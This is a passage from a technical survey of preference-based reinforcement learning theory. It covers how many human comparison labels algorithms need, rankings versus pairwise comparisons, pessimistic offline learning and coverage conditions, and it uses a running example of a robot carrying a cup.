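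None of these lower bounds grows with κ, but every finite-time regret guarantee in the table that assumes a logistic link has a leading term multiplied by κ or its square root. Ben Yahmed and colleagues confined κ to a lower-order term for one-step problems. Doing the same for trajectories would matter more in practice than further improving the dependence on d, because κ grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

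## How many human labels are needed

Most of the algorithms described so far ask the judge for a label, meaning one answer to one comparison, after every pair of episodes. They could often use far fewer labels, because labels help the learner estimate only the score, not the environment. For example, in a problem with 100 states, 10 actions and a score that is linear in 10 features, the learner has to estimate 100,000 transition probabilities and 10 weights, but it needs labels only for the weights.

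### An interface between the judge and the algorithm

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, leave an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged and put a program between it and the judge. The algorithm requests rewards as usual, and the program, which they call the Preference-to-Reward interface, supplies them as follows:

1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference. Start with the set of all score functions in a known class.
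2. When the algorithm requests the score of a trajectory τ, compute s(τ) − s(τ₀) under every function in the set. If all the results lie within 2ε₀ of one another, return any of them without consulting the judge.
3. Otherwise, have the judge compare τ with τ₀ m times. Turn the share of wins into a score gap by inverting the link function, and return that gap.
4. Drop every function whose gaps for the judged trajectories are too far from the measured ones.

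The algorithm receives scores relative to τ₀, which does not affect which policy is best.

Suppose the reference for the robot with the cup is an episode in which it stands still, with a score of 0. The judge prefers a floor trip to this 88% of the time (a gap of 2), a dry crossing 95% of the time (a gap of 3) and a spill 27% of the time (a gap of −1). These three gaps are enough to determine the score's three unknown weights. If the program has measured the gaps precisely enough, it can score another ten million episodes without another label, including kinds the judge has never seen, such as one in which the robot stops halfway.

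The guarantee concerns any algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best even when every reward it receives is wrong by up to g(ε). With the interface, the algorithm needs the same number of episodes as with true rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most of order

κ² d_R² / g(ε)²,

where d_R is the eluder dimension of the class of score functions, extended to allow for an unknown constant. The program consults the judge about a trajectory only if plausible scores disagree on it, so the eluder dimension limits how many trajectories need judging to about d_R. The second factor of d_R comes from the precision each one needs. After m comparisons, the share of wins is off by about 1/√m, and inverting the link can magnify this error to κ/√m. The squared errors of d_R trajectories have to add up to no more than about g(ε)², so m must be about κ²d_R/g(ε)². The number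 of episodes does not appear in the bound at all.

Like the regret guarantees, this guarantee is very conservative. For the cup robot, scores relative to the reference lie between −3 and 3, so κ is about 22. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 440,000 labels, even without its constants and logarithms. The large-sample formula, in contrast, gives about 3,700 comparisons to estimate the three gaps with a standard error of 0.1 each.

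The number of labels also stays small only when the score has a short description. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward at every step, so Wang and colleagues have the judge compare single steps instead of trajectories. If every combination of state and action has its own unknown reward, a judgement about one state gives no information about another, and their bounds are H³n_S n_A/ε² episodes and κ²H²(n_S n_A)²/ε² labels. With ten states, four actions and five steps, the label bound is at least 128 times the episode bound.

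Wang and colleagues also modify one algorithm internally, so that it compares a new trajectory with the reference in every round. Its label bound grows linearly with d_R, whereas the bound for the same algorithm used as a black box behind the interface grows with the cube of d_R. However, the modified algorithm's number of labels also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn, a dependence the interface avoids.

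### Exploring before asking

With the interface, the judge must be available during training, although only for a limited number of batches of questions. Collecting all the labels at once, as developers of language models usually do, would be more convenient. But the trajectories would already have to cover the behaviour that matters, and finding such trajectories is itself an exploration problem.

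*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by choosing every comparison before collecting any labels. Its algorithm, REGIME, first explores the environment without rewards until it has a transition model that is accurate for every policy. It then chooses pairs of policies using the same width as LPbRL. The width depends on the features of the policies and of the pairs already chosen, but not on the judge's answers, so REGIME can list all the pairs in advance by repeatedly picking the widest pair and updating the matrix as if that comparison had been made. It then runs each pair once, collects all the labels, estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, and computes the best policy under the estimated score.

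For finite states and actions, and leaving out the dependence on H and the ranges of features and weights, Zhan and colleagues give these requirements:

| Method | Pairs of trajectories | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| LPbRL | (n_S² n_A d + κ²d²)/ε² | the same number |
| REGIME | (n_S² n_A d + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

In the problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 features, REGIME needs nearly 400 times fewer labels if κ is 5.1, which corresponds to scores between 0 and 1. If scores range over 10 points, κ is about 22,000 and the κ²d² term is so large that the saving disappears. Separating exploration from labelling means that no labels are needed to learn the transitions, but it doesn't reduce the number needed when the judge's choices are nearly certain.

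Choosing comparisons without using earlier answers also wastes some labels. LPbRL stops comparing the floor route with standing still once the answers have ruled out standing still, but REGIME keeps such pairs. The advantage of REGIME is that its trajectories can be reused for a second judge with different weights, who only has to supply new labels. Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between actions. The number of labels needed then depends on how much a single bad action can lower the score, which may be far less than the largest score of a trajectory, but the judge has to know what the best policy would do next.

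Like LPbRL, REGIME requires an impractical search over all pairs of policies. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by using experimental design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to maximise the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood. Schacht and colleagues express the information through how often each policy visits each state at each step. There are only H × n_S such frequencies per policy, while the number of trajectories grows exponentially with H. For finite problems, they prove that every local maximum of the resulting objective is also a global maximum, so standard methods find the best set of policies. They assume that the transition probabilities are known.

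The information in a choice depends on the weights, which are unknown when the questions are designed. Schacht and colleagues therefore treat all the options in a question as equally likely to win. This overstates the value of easy questions. For two options whose scores differ by 5, the assumed information is about 37 times the true amount. The resulting design may use labels on comparisons with obvious answers.

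In tests on a text-to-image model, policies assembled prompts word by word and a judge picked among the resulting images. The method needed fewer queries than random selection. The judges were programs with a known score and the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which stood in for a user. No people served as judges.

### Asking only about uncertain choices

A learner that must keep regret low cannot plan everything in advance, but it can skip questions as it goes. Wu and Sun do this in PR-LSVI, the algorithm that adds random noise to its estimated weights. After running two policies, it draws two noisy weight vectors and computes how much the score gap between the two trajectories differs under them. It asks the judge to compare the trajectories only if the average difference over many such draws exceeds a threshold c. For Gaussian noise, this average is proportional to √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the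 difference in features between the trajectories and Σ is much like V in the confidence ellipsoid. Two floor trips have identical features, so the algorithm never asks the judge to compare them.

The threshold adds a term of order cT√d to the regret and limits the number of labels to order d⁴(κ + W²)²/c². Ignoring factors other than T, setting c = T^(−b), with b between 0 and ½, gives regret of order T^(1−b) and labels of order T^(2b). Over a million rounds, b = ½ allows a label in every round and gives an average regret per round of order 0.001. With b = ¼, about a thousand labels are enough, but the average regret is of order 0.03. In general, an average regret of ε takes about 1/ε² labels, regardless of the number of rounds.

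Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues prove in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. The other factors in PR-LSVI's bound could be improved considerably. With ten states and four actions, d = 40, so d⁴ alone is about 2.6 million.

PR-LSVI may also ask questions whose answers cannot change its choice. If the learner has established that the floor route beats standing still by 1 to 3 points, it may still ask for comparisons to narrow that range, although the better option is already clear. Sekhari and colleagues use a rule that avoids this. In each round, their learner faces a situation with A possible actions. The learner keeps all preference functions that agree with its past predictions on the questions it has asked, and lists every action that at least one of these functions ranks first.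 If the list has one action, the learner takes it without asking. Otherwise, it has the judge compare actions from the list.

If the best action beats every other by at least Δ in every situation, the number of labels is at most of order A³d_E²/Δ², multiplied by a factor for the size of the class of preference functions, where d_E is the eluder dimension of that class. Apart from logarithmic factors, this bound does not grow with the number of rounds, T. Reducing Δ from 0.2 to 0.02 raises it a hundredfold. Some of this increase is unavoidable. For any algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret, Sekhari and colleagues construct a problem in which the learner needs a number of labels proportional to T. The actions in that problem are so close that confusing them adds little regret in any one round, and a rule with a threshold on uncertainty would leave such ties unresolved.

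For tasks with H steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of the learner for each step, which multiplies the label bound by H. The judge compares two actions by the return expected if the judge took over afterwards, so a learner can outperform its judge. For example, a judge who always carries the cup across the rug out of habit scores 1.8, but the same judge would score 2 by finishing a floor trip that had already begun. This judge's answers favour a step along the floor, so a learner that follows them scores 2.

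### Rankings instead of pairs

Each label carries more information if the judge ranks several options. Rankings are usually modelled with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge picks a favourite from all K options, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. The probability of each pick is e^s for the chosen option divided by the sum of e^s over the options still available. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For the cup robot, the judge puts the dry crossing first with probability 0.72 and then prefers the floor trip to the spill with probability 0.95, so the judge gives the correct ranking 69% of the time.

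A ranking of K options implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise results, but they are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. The table shows how many separate pairwise comparisons one answer replaces when all options have equal scores, calculated with the large-sample formula.

| Options | Pairs in the ranking | Worth of a full ranking | Worth of naming only the best |
|---|---|---|---|
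| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 1.7 |

Consistent with these figures, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that, over 25 queries, learning from rankings of three options worked as well as the standard preference update with five options. The experiment used a driving task and a lunar lander.

Naming only the best option is even less informative when some options rarely win. If the judge picks a favourite from a dry crossing, a floor trip and a spill, the spill wins only about once in 76 rounds, so the answers contain little information about how bad it is. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) proves that this difficulty is unavoidable. The task is to order a fixed list of items correctly, except for pairs whose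 scores differ by less than ε. With full rankings, the number of answers needed grows as V/ε² for small ε, where V bounds the variance of the judge's noise, and only logarithmically with the length of the list. With winners alone, that number also depends on the smallest probability that any item wins.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses two ways to estimate the weights from rankings. One maximises the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the whole ranking. The other splits each ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model as if the pairs were independent, which is how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

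Both estimates converge to the true weights. In large samples, the whole-ranking method has the smaller variance because it uses the correct joint probability of the results. However, its finite-sample error bound contains a factor of K², or 49 for seven options, which the bound for the split method does not. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of the whole-ranking method is loose, and their simulation supports this. With three features and up to 500 rankings of four or nine options, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error as the samples grew, and its advantage was larger with nine options.

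Neither bound improves when K grows, although longer rankings clearly contain more information. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, found the same problem in other work: two guarantees for learners that choose their questions contain a factor of K³. They then proved the first guarantee that does improve. In their setting, a prompt arrives in each round, and the learner selects up to K responses for the judge to rank. After T rounds of K responses each, the learned policy falls short of the best by at most about

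d/√(KT),

plus a term that shrinks faster with T. The number of rankings needed for a given accuracy therefore falls in proportion to 1/K. Their lower bound is of order d/(K√T), so a reduction of up to 1/K² remains possible in theory.

The algorithm starts with the pair of responses whose comparison is most informative and keeps adding responses as long as the average uncertainty of the set does not fall. The information from a round is roughly this average multiplied by the number of responses. Since the information summed over rounds can grow only as d log T, uncertainty falls faster with larger sets.

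Lee and colleagues also remove from the leading term the factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores, but it remains in the second term as e^(6B), where B is the largest possible length of the weight vector. With d = 5, K = 5 and B = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term exceeds the second only after about 20 million rounds. In their simulation with five features, longer rankings helped within 200 rounds, so the advantage appeared much sooner than the theorem guarantees.

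The choice of options shown to the judge also matters. In the same simulation, with five options per round, the shortfall after 200 rounds was about 0.07 with random sets and 0.02 with sets chosen by the algorithm. These figures are for the split method, which outperformed the whole-ranking method here. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared the two estimates on data that neither method had selected, whereas Lee and colleagues compared complete algorithms. To select options under the Plackett–Luce likelihood, the whole-ranking method has to approximate an average over possible rankings, and Lee and colleagues attribute its weaker performance to errors in this approximation.

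All of this assumes that people rank the way the model describes. Wang and colleagues extend their interface to rankings by showing the judge several copies of the same two trajectories and taking a separate comparison from each pair of copies. Under the Plackett–Luce model, these comparisons are independent, and the number of queries falls in proportion to 1/K for moderate K. Wang and colleagues concede that a real person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Xu and Kankanhalli showed that when preferences are nearly certain, small changes in some preference probabilities can cause disproportionate changes in others. This affects both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, although Plackett–Luce is more robust.

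A longer ranking also takes more work. Sorting seven responses two at a time can require 13 comparisons, more than the 8.8 that the ranking is worth. But the annotator reads only seven responses, whereas nine separate pairs would contain 18. Rankings therefore help more with long texts than with clips that a person can compare in a few seconds. Memory also limits how long a ranking can be, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to rank no more than seven options at once. Tang and Feng observe in *Beyond Pairwise* that developers of language models have mostly had annotators pick the better of two responses.

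### Label counts in experiments

Experiments use far fewer labels than the guarantees require. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 700 human labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They also ran the tasks and games with a simulated judge, a program that answered according to the true reward. Wu and Sun report that InstructGPT used about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

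| Experiment | Who judged | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2017 | People | About 700 comparisons per task |
| Atari games, 2017 | People | 5,500 comparisons per game |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | People | About 30,000 pieces of feedback |
| Search questions (TREC-DL) and chatbot prompts (Nectar), 2025 | A reward model with 7 billion parameters | 20,000 rankings per run |

The last row is from the experiments of Lee and colleagues, in which longer rankings again led to better policies. The units in the table differ. If each piece of feedback for InstructGPT were a ranking of four responses, the total would be 180,000 pairs, and with nine responses it would exceed a million. Simulated judges also make learning easier, because their labels follow the assumed model exactly and are unaffected by fatigue or changing standards. Label counts from simulations show how an algorithm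 performs when its assumptions hold, and learning from human judges will probably take more labels. Some recent work on learning rewards replaces human judges altogether. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* gets its rankings from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Labels then become cheap, and the main concern is whether the model's choices match those of people.

For a linear score between 0 and 1 on the 4,096 internal features of LLaMA 7B, REGIME's theoretical expression for the number of labels, κ²d²/ε², gives 43 billion at ε = 0.1, more than a million times InstructGPT's count. Part of the difference comes from d. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually occupy only a low-dimensional part of the feature space. If ten dimensions were enough, the expression would give about 260,000. Another reason for the difference is that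 the theory guarantees a policy within ε of the best for any weights the judge might have, while the experiments only showed that the trained systems performed well on particular tasks.

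## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The algorithms in the last two sections choose which trajectories the judge compares. Often a learner has only comparisons recorded earlier, for example because trying new policies is dangerous or the annotators have finished their work. This is the offline setting. Its main difficulty is that an estimated score can predict the recorded choices well and still be too high for a policy that the data barely cover. An online learner would run that policy, observe its losses and lower the estimate, but an offline learner can't collect the comparisons needed to make this correction.

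### Two routes and a lucky streak

Suppose the robot with the cup has a second route across the floor, on which it always bumps a chair and loses 1 point. The true scores are 2 for the clear route, 1 for the chair route and 0 for standing still. The recorded data compare each route with standing still, the clear route 200 times and the chair route only 10 times. Suppose the chair route wins nine of its ten comparisons. It would win about 73% in the long run, but it has a 20% chance of winning at least nine out of ten.

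| | Clear route | Chair route |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with standing still | 200 | 10 |
| Wins | 176 | 9 |
| Estimated score | 1.99 | 2.20 |
| Standard error | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Estimate minus two standard errors | 1.56 | 0.09 |

A learner that picks the route with the highest estimate takes the chair route, but if it first subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, it takes the clear route, which is better. Choosing the option whose lowest plausible value is highest is called pessimism.

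The more options there are, the more likely it is that one of them wins many of its comparisons by luck. With 20 chair routes and ten comparisons for each, the chance that at least one wins nine or more is 99%.

A pessimistic learner can also reject a good option. If the chair route truly scored 3, the judge would have to compare it with standing still about 43 times before the learner took it. But this is the only kind of error that affects the learner's guarantee. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the guarantee for plain estimates depends on the worst estimation error over all options, while the guarantee for lower bounds depends only on the uncertainty about the best option.

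### A case where more data do not help

Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which maximum likelihood fails however large the dataset is. It has four actions with two features each (omitting a third feature that is zero for every action), and the true weights are −1 and 0.1. The true scores are −0.9 for a₁, −1 for a₂, 0 for a₃ and 0.1 for a₄. The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one comparison of a₂ with a₃.

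Since a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, the n − 1 comparisons measure only the second weight. The learner can estimate the first weight only from the single remaining comparison, in which the judge prefers the worse action, a₂, with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When that happens, a larger first weight always fits the data better, so the estimate of the first weight rises until the weight vector reaches its maximum length, 2 in this example. The estimate is then about 1.36 instead of −1.

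The estimated weights fit the recorded choices better than the true weights do, but they put the two worst actions at the top. The learner picks a₁ and loses 1 point compared with a₄. For large n the expected loss is about 0.27, and further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not reduce it. (Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1.)

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The pessimistic version of maximum likelihood has four steps:

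1. Estimate the weights ŵ as before, and compute V, the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all comparisons. In the example, V has the entries 1 and n − 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. Choose a reference vector v and subtract it from every action's features. Here, let v be the features of a₃, which are both zero.
3. Compute a penalty for each action, b√((φ(a) − v)ᵀV⁻¹(φ(a) − v)), where the multiplier b comes from the confidence ellipsoid for the weights.
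4. Choose the action with the highest value of ⟨φ(a) − v, ŵ⟩ minus the penalty.

The table shows the result after 10,000 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one unlucky comparison of a₂ with a₃, with b = 5 for illustration.

| Action | Features | True score | Estimate | Penalty | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
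| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The learner now picks a₄, even though a₄ does not appear in the data. It differs from a₃ in the same feature in which a₁ differs from a₂, so every comparison of a₁ with a₂ reduces the penalty for a₄. The penalties for a₁ and a₂ stay near 5 because only one comparison concerns the first feature. With fewer than 2,500 comparisons of a₁ with a₂, the learner would pick a₃ and lose only 0.1.

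Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons. The weights converged in the directions that the data covered, but the policy based on plain maximum likelihood remained poor. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrank towards zero.

The method needs a reference because comparisons measure only differences. Without one, a feature shared by all actions would give every action a very large penalty. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts a baseline for the same reason, in a setting where the trajectories have been recorded but the judge has not yet compared them.

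The choice of reference can determine which action the learner picks. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, but in their own example this rule leads to the wrong action. The most common vector there is that of a₂, which takes part in every comparison. With a₂ as the reference, a₁ has a penalty of 0.05 while a₃ and a₄ have penalties of about 5, so the learner picks a₁ whichever way the single comparison went. The data contain little information about whether a₁ and a₂ are better or worse than a₃ and a₄, so a pessimistic learner stays with the pair that contains its reference and cannot find out that the reference was a bad one, although it can still improve on it.

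### The guarantee and its coverage term

Let π̂ be the pessimistic policy and u = φ(π\*) − v the difference between the best policy's average features and the reference. Let Σ = V/n be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, and suppose that it is invertible. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

s(π\*) − s(π̂) ≤ C κ √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

where C is a numerical constant.

To see why only π\* appears on the right, write L(π) for a policy's penalised value, and measure true scores relative to the reference as well. The shortfall is then the sum of three differences:

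- s(π\*) − L(π\*), which is at most about twice the penalty for π\*
- L(π\*) − L(π̂), which is zero or negative because π̂ has the highest penalised value
- L(π̂) − s(π̂), which is zero or negative because L is a lower bound on the true score

The bound does not depend on how much the learner overestimates any other policy, as long as the penalty is at least as large as the overestimate.

The last factor, √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), is the coverage term. It is large when the best policy differs from the reference along a direction in which the recorded pairs rarely differ. In the four-action example, it is about 1 when a₃ is the reference, so the bound shrinks as 1/√n. When a₂ is the reference, it is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows.

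The same bound holds if π\* is replaced by any other policy. Even if the data do not cover the best policy, the bound therefore still limits how far the learned policy falls short of good policies that the data do cover. For problems in which the coverage term is at most Λ, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of Λ√(d/n), so the bound's dependence on d, n and coverage cannot be improved. The lower bound does not contain κ.

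### Coverage of whole trajectories

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends pessimism from linear scores to general classes of score functions, such as neural networks. The score may depend on the whole trajectory in any way. The paper's algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every score function whose log-likelihood is close to the highest. For each policy, it finds the function in this set that gives the policy the smallest advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories. It then returns the policy whose smallest advantage is largest.

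The shortfall compared with a target policy is at most of order κC√(log(N/δ)/n), where N measures the size of the class and C is the coverage coefficient:

C is the largest value that a ratio of two errors takes over the score functions in the class. The numerator is the average error in the score gap between target and reference trajectories, and the denominator is the root-mean-square error in the score gaps of the recorded pairs.

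C is zero if this ratio is negative for every function, or if the target is the reference itself. A learner that uses the recorded behaviour as its reference therefore finds a policy at least as good as that behaviour, apart from a small error in estimating the average score of the recordings.

In the worst case, C² equals the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. Theorists call this trajectory coverage. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, in which the data include a reward for every step, needs only per-step coverage, which compares the probabilities of single state-action pairs. For example, if the recorded policy chose between two actions at random and the target always takes the same one, the per-step ratio is 2 for any episode length, but the trajectory ratio is 2^H, or 1,024 for ten steps.

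Zhan and colleagues show with an example that per-step coverage can be insufficient even if the score is a sum over steps. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and can turn left or right at each. Half of the recorded trajectories are left–right and half are right–left, so the data include both turns at both junctions. One possible judge gives a point for every left turn, and another gives a point for every right turn. Both give every recorded trajectory 1 point, so they choose between these trajectories at random and the learner cannot tell which judge it has. However, the first judge would give left–left 2 points and the second would give it 0. Whatever policy the learner picks, it falls at least 1 point short of the best for one of the two judges.

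Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from this result that learning from recorded preferences is strictly harder than learning from recorded rewards, but this depends on how the data were collected. A robot produces only left–right and right–left trajectories if its second turn is always the opposite of its first. If it chose each turn at random, the data would also contain left–left and right–right trajectories, and comparing those two would distinguish the judges.

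*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that per-step coverage is enough, at the cost of factors polynomial in H, if the score is a sum over steps and the recorded trajectories come from one policy that considers only the current state. Its main theorem is about recorded total rewards, and the paper extends it to Bradley–Terry preferences. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses pessimism to reduce the requirement to per-step coverage of the best policy alone. Its bound for preferences is of order H²√(C_sa/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the link function and the range of returns, where C_sa is the largest per-step ratio. Trajectory coverage therefore matters most when the score is not a sum over steps, or when the data mix several policies or come from a policy with memory.

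### Comparing single actions

The problem at the two junctions disappears if the judges compare single actions. They give different answers when asked to choose between left and right at the first junction, because nothing at the second junction can cancel the difference.

In Zhan and colleagues' version of this setting, the score of an action is Q\*, the expected return if the best policy takes over afterwards. The learner fits the differences in Q\* by maximum likelihood and takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. Three conditions on the data are sufficient:

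- The recorded states include those that the best policy visits.
- In these states, one of the two compared actions is often enough the best policy's action.
- The other compared action ranges over all the alternatives.

The person collecting the comparisons can usually ensure that the last condition holds, even if they cannot control which states occur. κ also becomes smaller because only the effect of a single action matters, as in the action-based version of REGIME.

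This method uses no pessimism. Zhu and colleagues explain that pessimism is hard to add because it needs a lower bound on the value of every policy, and the comparisons provide information only about the best policy's Q-values. Zhan and colleagues instead assume that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. If the best action beats every other by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². If near-ties are more frequent, the number can grow faster than 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

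Action comparisons therefore demand less of the data but, like segment regret, more of the judge.

### Making pessimism computable

FREEHAND is difficult to run because, for every policy, it has to search a complicated set of score functions for the worst one. If the transition probabilities are unknown, it must also search a set of transition models. For practical use, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the hard limit on the set with a penalty. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a similar idea in Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), an algorithm with a guarantee.

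MCP first fits a score function and a transition model by maximum likelihood. It then alternates between two steps. It looks for a score function and transition model under which the current policy does poorly relative to the reference, with a penalty for departing from the fitted models on the recorded data. It then shifts the policy towards actions that do well under these unfavourable models. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

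The theorem assumes that the true score and transitions belong to the chosen classes, that scores lie between 0 and R, and that the data cover the target policy. After enough rounds, the shortfall is at most of order

κRC_R√(log(N_R/δ)/n) + RH(C_P + M_P)√(log(N_P/δ)/n).

C_R and C_P measure how well the data cover the target policy for learning scores and transitions, respectively, and N_R and N_P measure the sizes of the two classes. M_P measures how much less accurate the transition models are under the policies that MCP produces during training than on the recorded data.

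Wang and Zhou describe MCP as the first method for this problem that is provably sample-efficient and computationally tractable when the data cover only some policies and the transitions are unknown. The term M_P weakens this claim because it can be large even when the data cover the target policy well, so the guarantee also depends on intermediate policies that nobody knows in advance. The recommended penalty strengths also depend on the unknown coverage terms. "Tractable" means that ordinary gradient methods can implement the algorithm, but the theorem assumes that MCP finds the worst-case models exactly in every round, which gradient training of a neural network cannot ensure.

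The experiments used eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 500 and 1,000 preferences for each. The table compares MCP with Kang and Oh's APPO and with MR, a baseline that fits an ordinary per-step reward model.

| | MCP | APPO | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank among six methods (1 is best) | 2.25 | 2.81 | 2.88 |
| Mean success rate over all 16 settings | 51% | 55% | 50% |
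| Button behind a wall, 1,000 preferences | 70% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Dial-turning, 1,000 preferences | 48% | 81% | 69% |
| Sweeping, 1,000 preferences | 21% | 17% | 88% |

MCP had the highest success rate in eight of the 16 settings and beat APPO in 11, which explains its good average rank. But APPO had the higher mean success rate, because most of MCP's leads were small and its deficits were large. Wang and Zhou ran MCP three times per setting and took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so small differences are hard to interpret.

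A further test on a lever-pulling task gives more direct evidence for pessimism. When Wang and Zhou removed either the penalty for deviating from the fitted score or the one for deviating from the fitted transitions, MCP made little progress. Removing the comparison to a reference made learning unstable.

### Starting offline and continuing online

Pessimism avoids uncertain actions, but if new comparisons are possible, exploration can test them. A few well-chosen comparisons can be more useful than a large recorded dataset. In the four-action example, about 20 further comparisons of a₂ with a₃ would reduce the standard error of the first weight to half the weight's true magnitude, which is usually enough to show that the weight is negative. Another 10,000 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ would not improve the estimate of that weight.

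Agnihotri and colleagues study this combination as a problem of best-policy identification. They measure simple regret, which is how far the learner's final policy falls short of the best policy, so bad episodes during learning do not count. The offline data may be biased or come from a rater of limited "competence", whose choices do not reliably reflect the true scores.

Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), explores much as Dueling Posterior Sampling does, by comparing the best policies for two random draws of rewards and transitions. It conditions these draws on the offline data from the start, so the two policies tend to differ where those data leave the scores uncertain.

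Agnihotri and colleagues give the first bounds for preference-based reinforcement learning on simple regret (how far the final policy falls short of the best), averaged over a prior distribution of problems. Their analysis relates this regret to the probability that the offline preferences alone would yield a policy within ε of the best. A faster, approximate version of their algorithm, PSPL, outperformed existing methods in simulated tasks and image generation. The guarantee relies on a prior and on a model of the rater's competence, whereas the pessimistic bounds hold for any true score in the assumed class.

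## What comparisons cost relative to numerical rewards

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing reward-based algorithms can learn from a wide range of preferences "with small or no extra costs", since their Preference-to-Reward interface requires no extra episodes. They reach this conclusion even though preferences seem to contain less information than rewards, because anyone who knows the rewards can simulate the judge.

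How much this proves depends on whether the numerical rewards are given per step or per trajectory. Going from per-step rewards to trajectory preferences discards information twice. The H rewards in a trajectory are first reduced to one number, and the numbers for two trajectories are then reduced to a choice between them. The interface handles only the second reduction. If the judge compares whole trajectories, the interface returns one number per trajectory, so the algorithm must already be able to learn from such rewards. If the judge compares single steps, any standard algorithm will work, but the judge has to say which steps were good.

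The number of labels is independent of the number of episodes only if the algorithm tolerates reward errors of a fixed size. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm that needs C episodes tolerate errors of order 1/C, but their label bound then grows as C². Algorithms for finitely many states and actions avoid this growth because they tolerate errors of order ε/H without modification.

### One number for a whole episode

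A robot that receives per-step rewards gets −4 when it spills the water. If it receives only the return, it gets −1 at the end and must compare many episodes to find which step lowered the return. Ren and Xie measure how much harder it is to learn from recorded data when only the return is available. In their setting, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and each of n trajectories has a single label between 0 and H whose expected value is the return.

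Their algorithm is called OPAC, for outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic. It starts from a policy that chooses actions at random and repeats two steps:

1. Choose per-step rewards and a value function together. The rewards along each trajectory should add up to its label, and the value of each action should equal its reward plus the value of the next state under the current policy. Among candidates that fit about equally well, favour those that give the current policy the smallest advantage over the recorded behaviour.
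2. Shift the policy towards the actions with higher values, by multiplying each action's probability by e^(value/η) and rescaling. Here η controls the size of the shift.

After K repetitions, OPAC returns one of the K policies at random. If the function classes are rich enough and K is at least the number of trajectories n, the returned policy's shortfall is at most of order H²√(C_sa/n), where C_sa is the largest per-step coverage ratio. About H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories are therefore enough to reduce the shortfall to ε.

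Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in the worst case. Their hard problem has H steps with two actions at each. One action has an expected reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and neither affects later steps. The recorded policy chooses actions at random, so C_sa is only 2. The label is H with probability equal to the return divided by H, and 0 otherwise.

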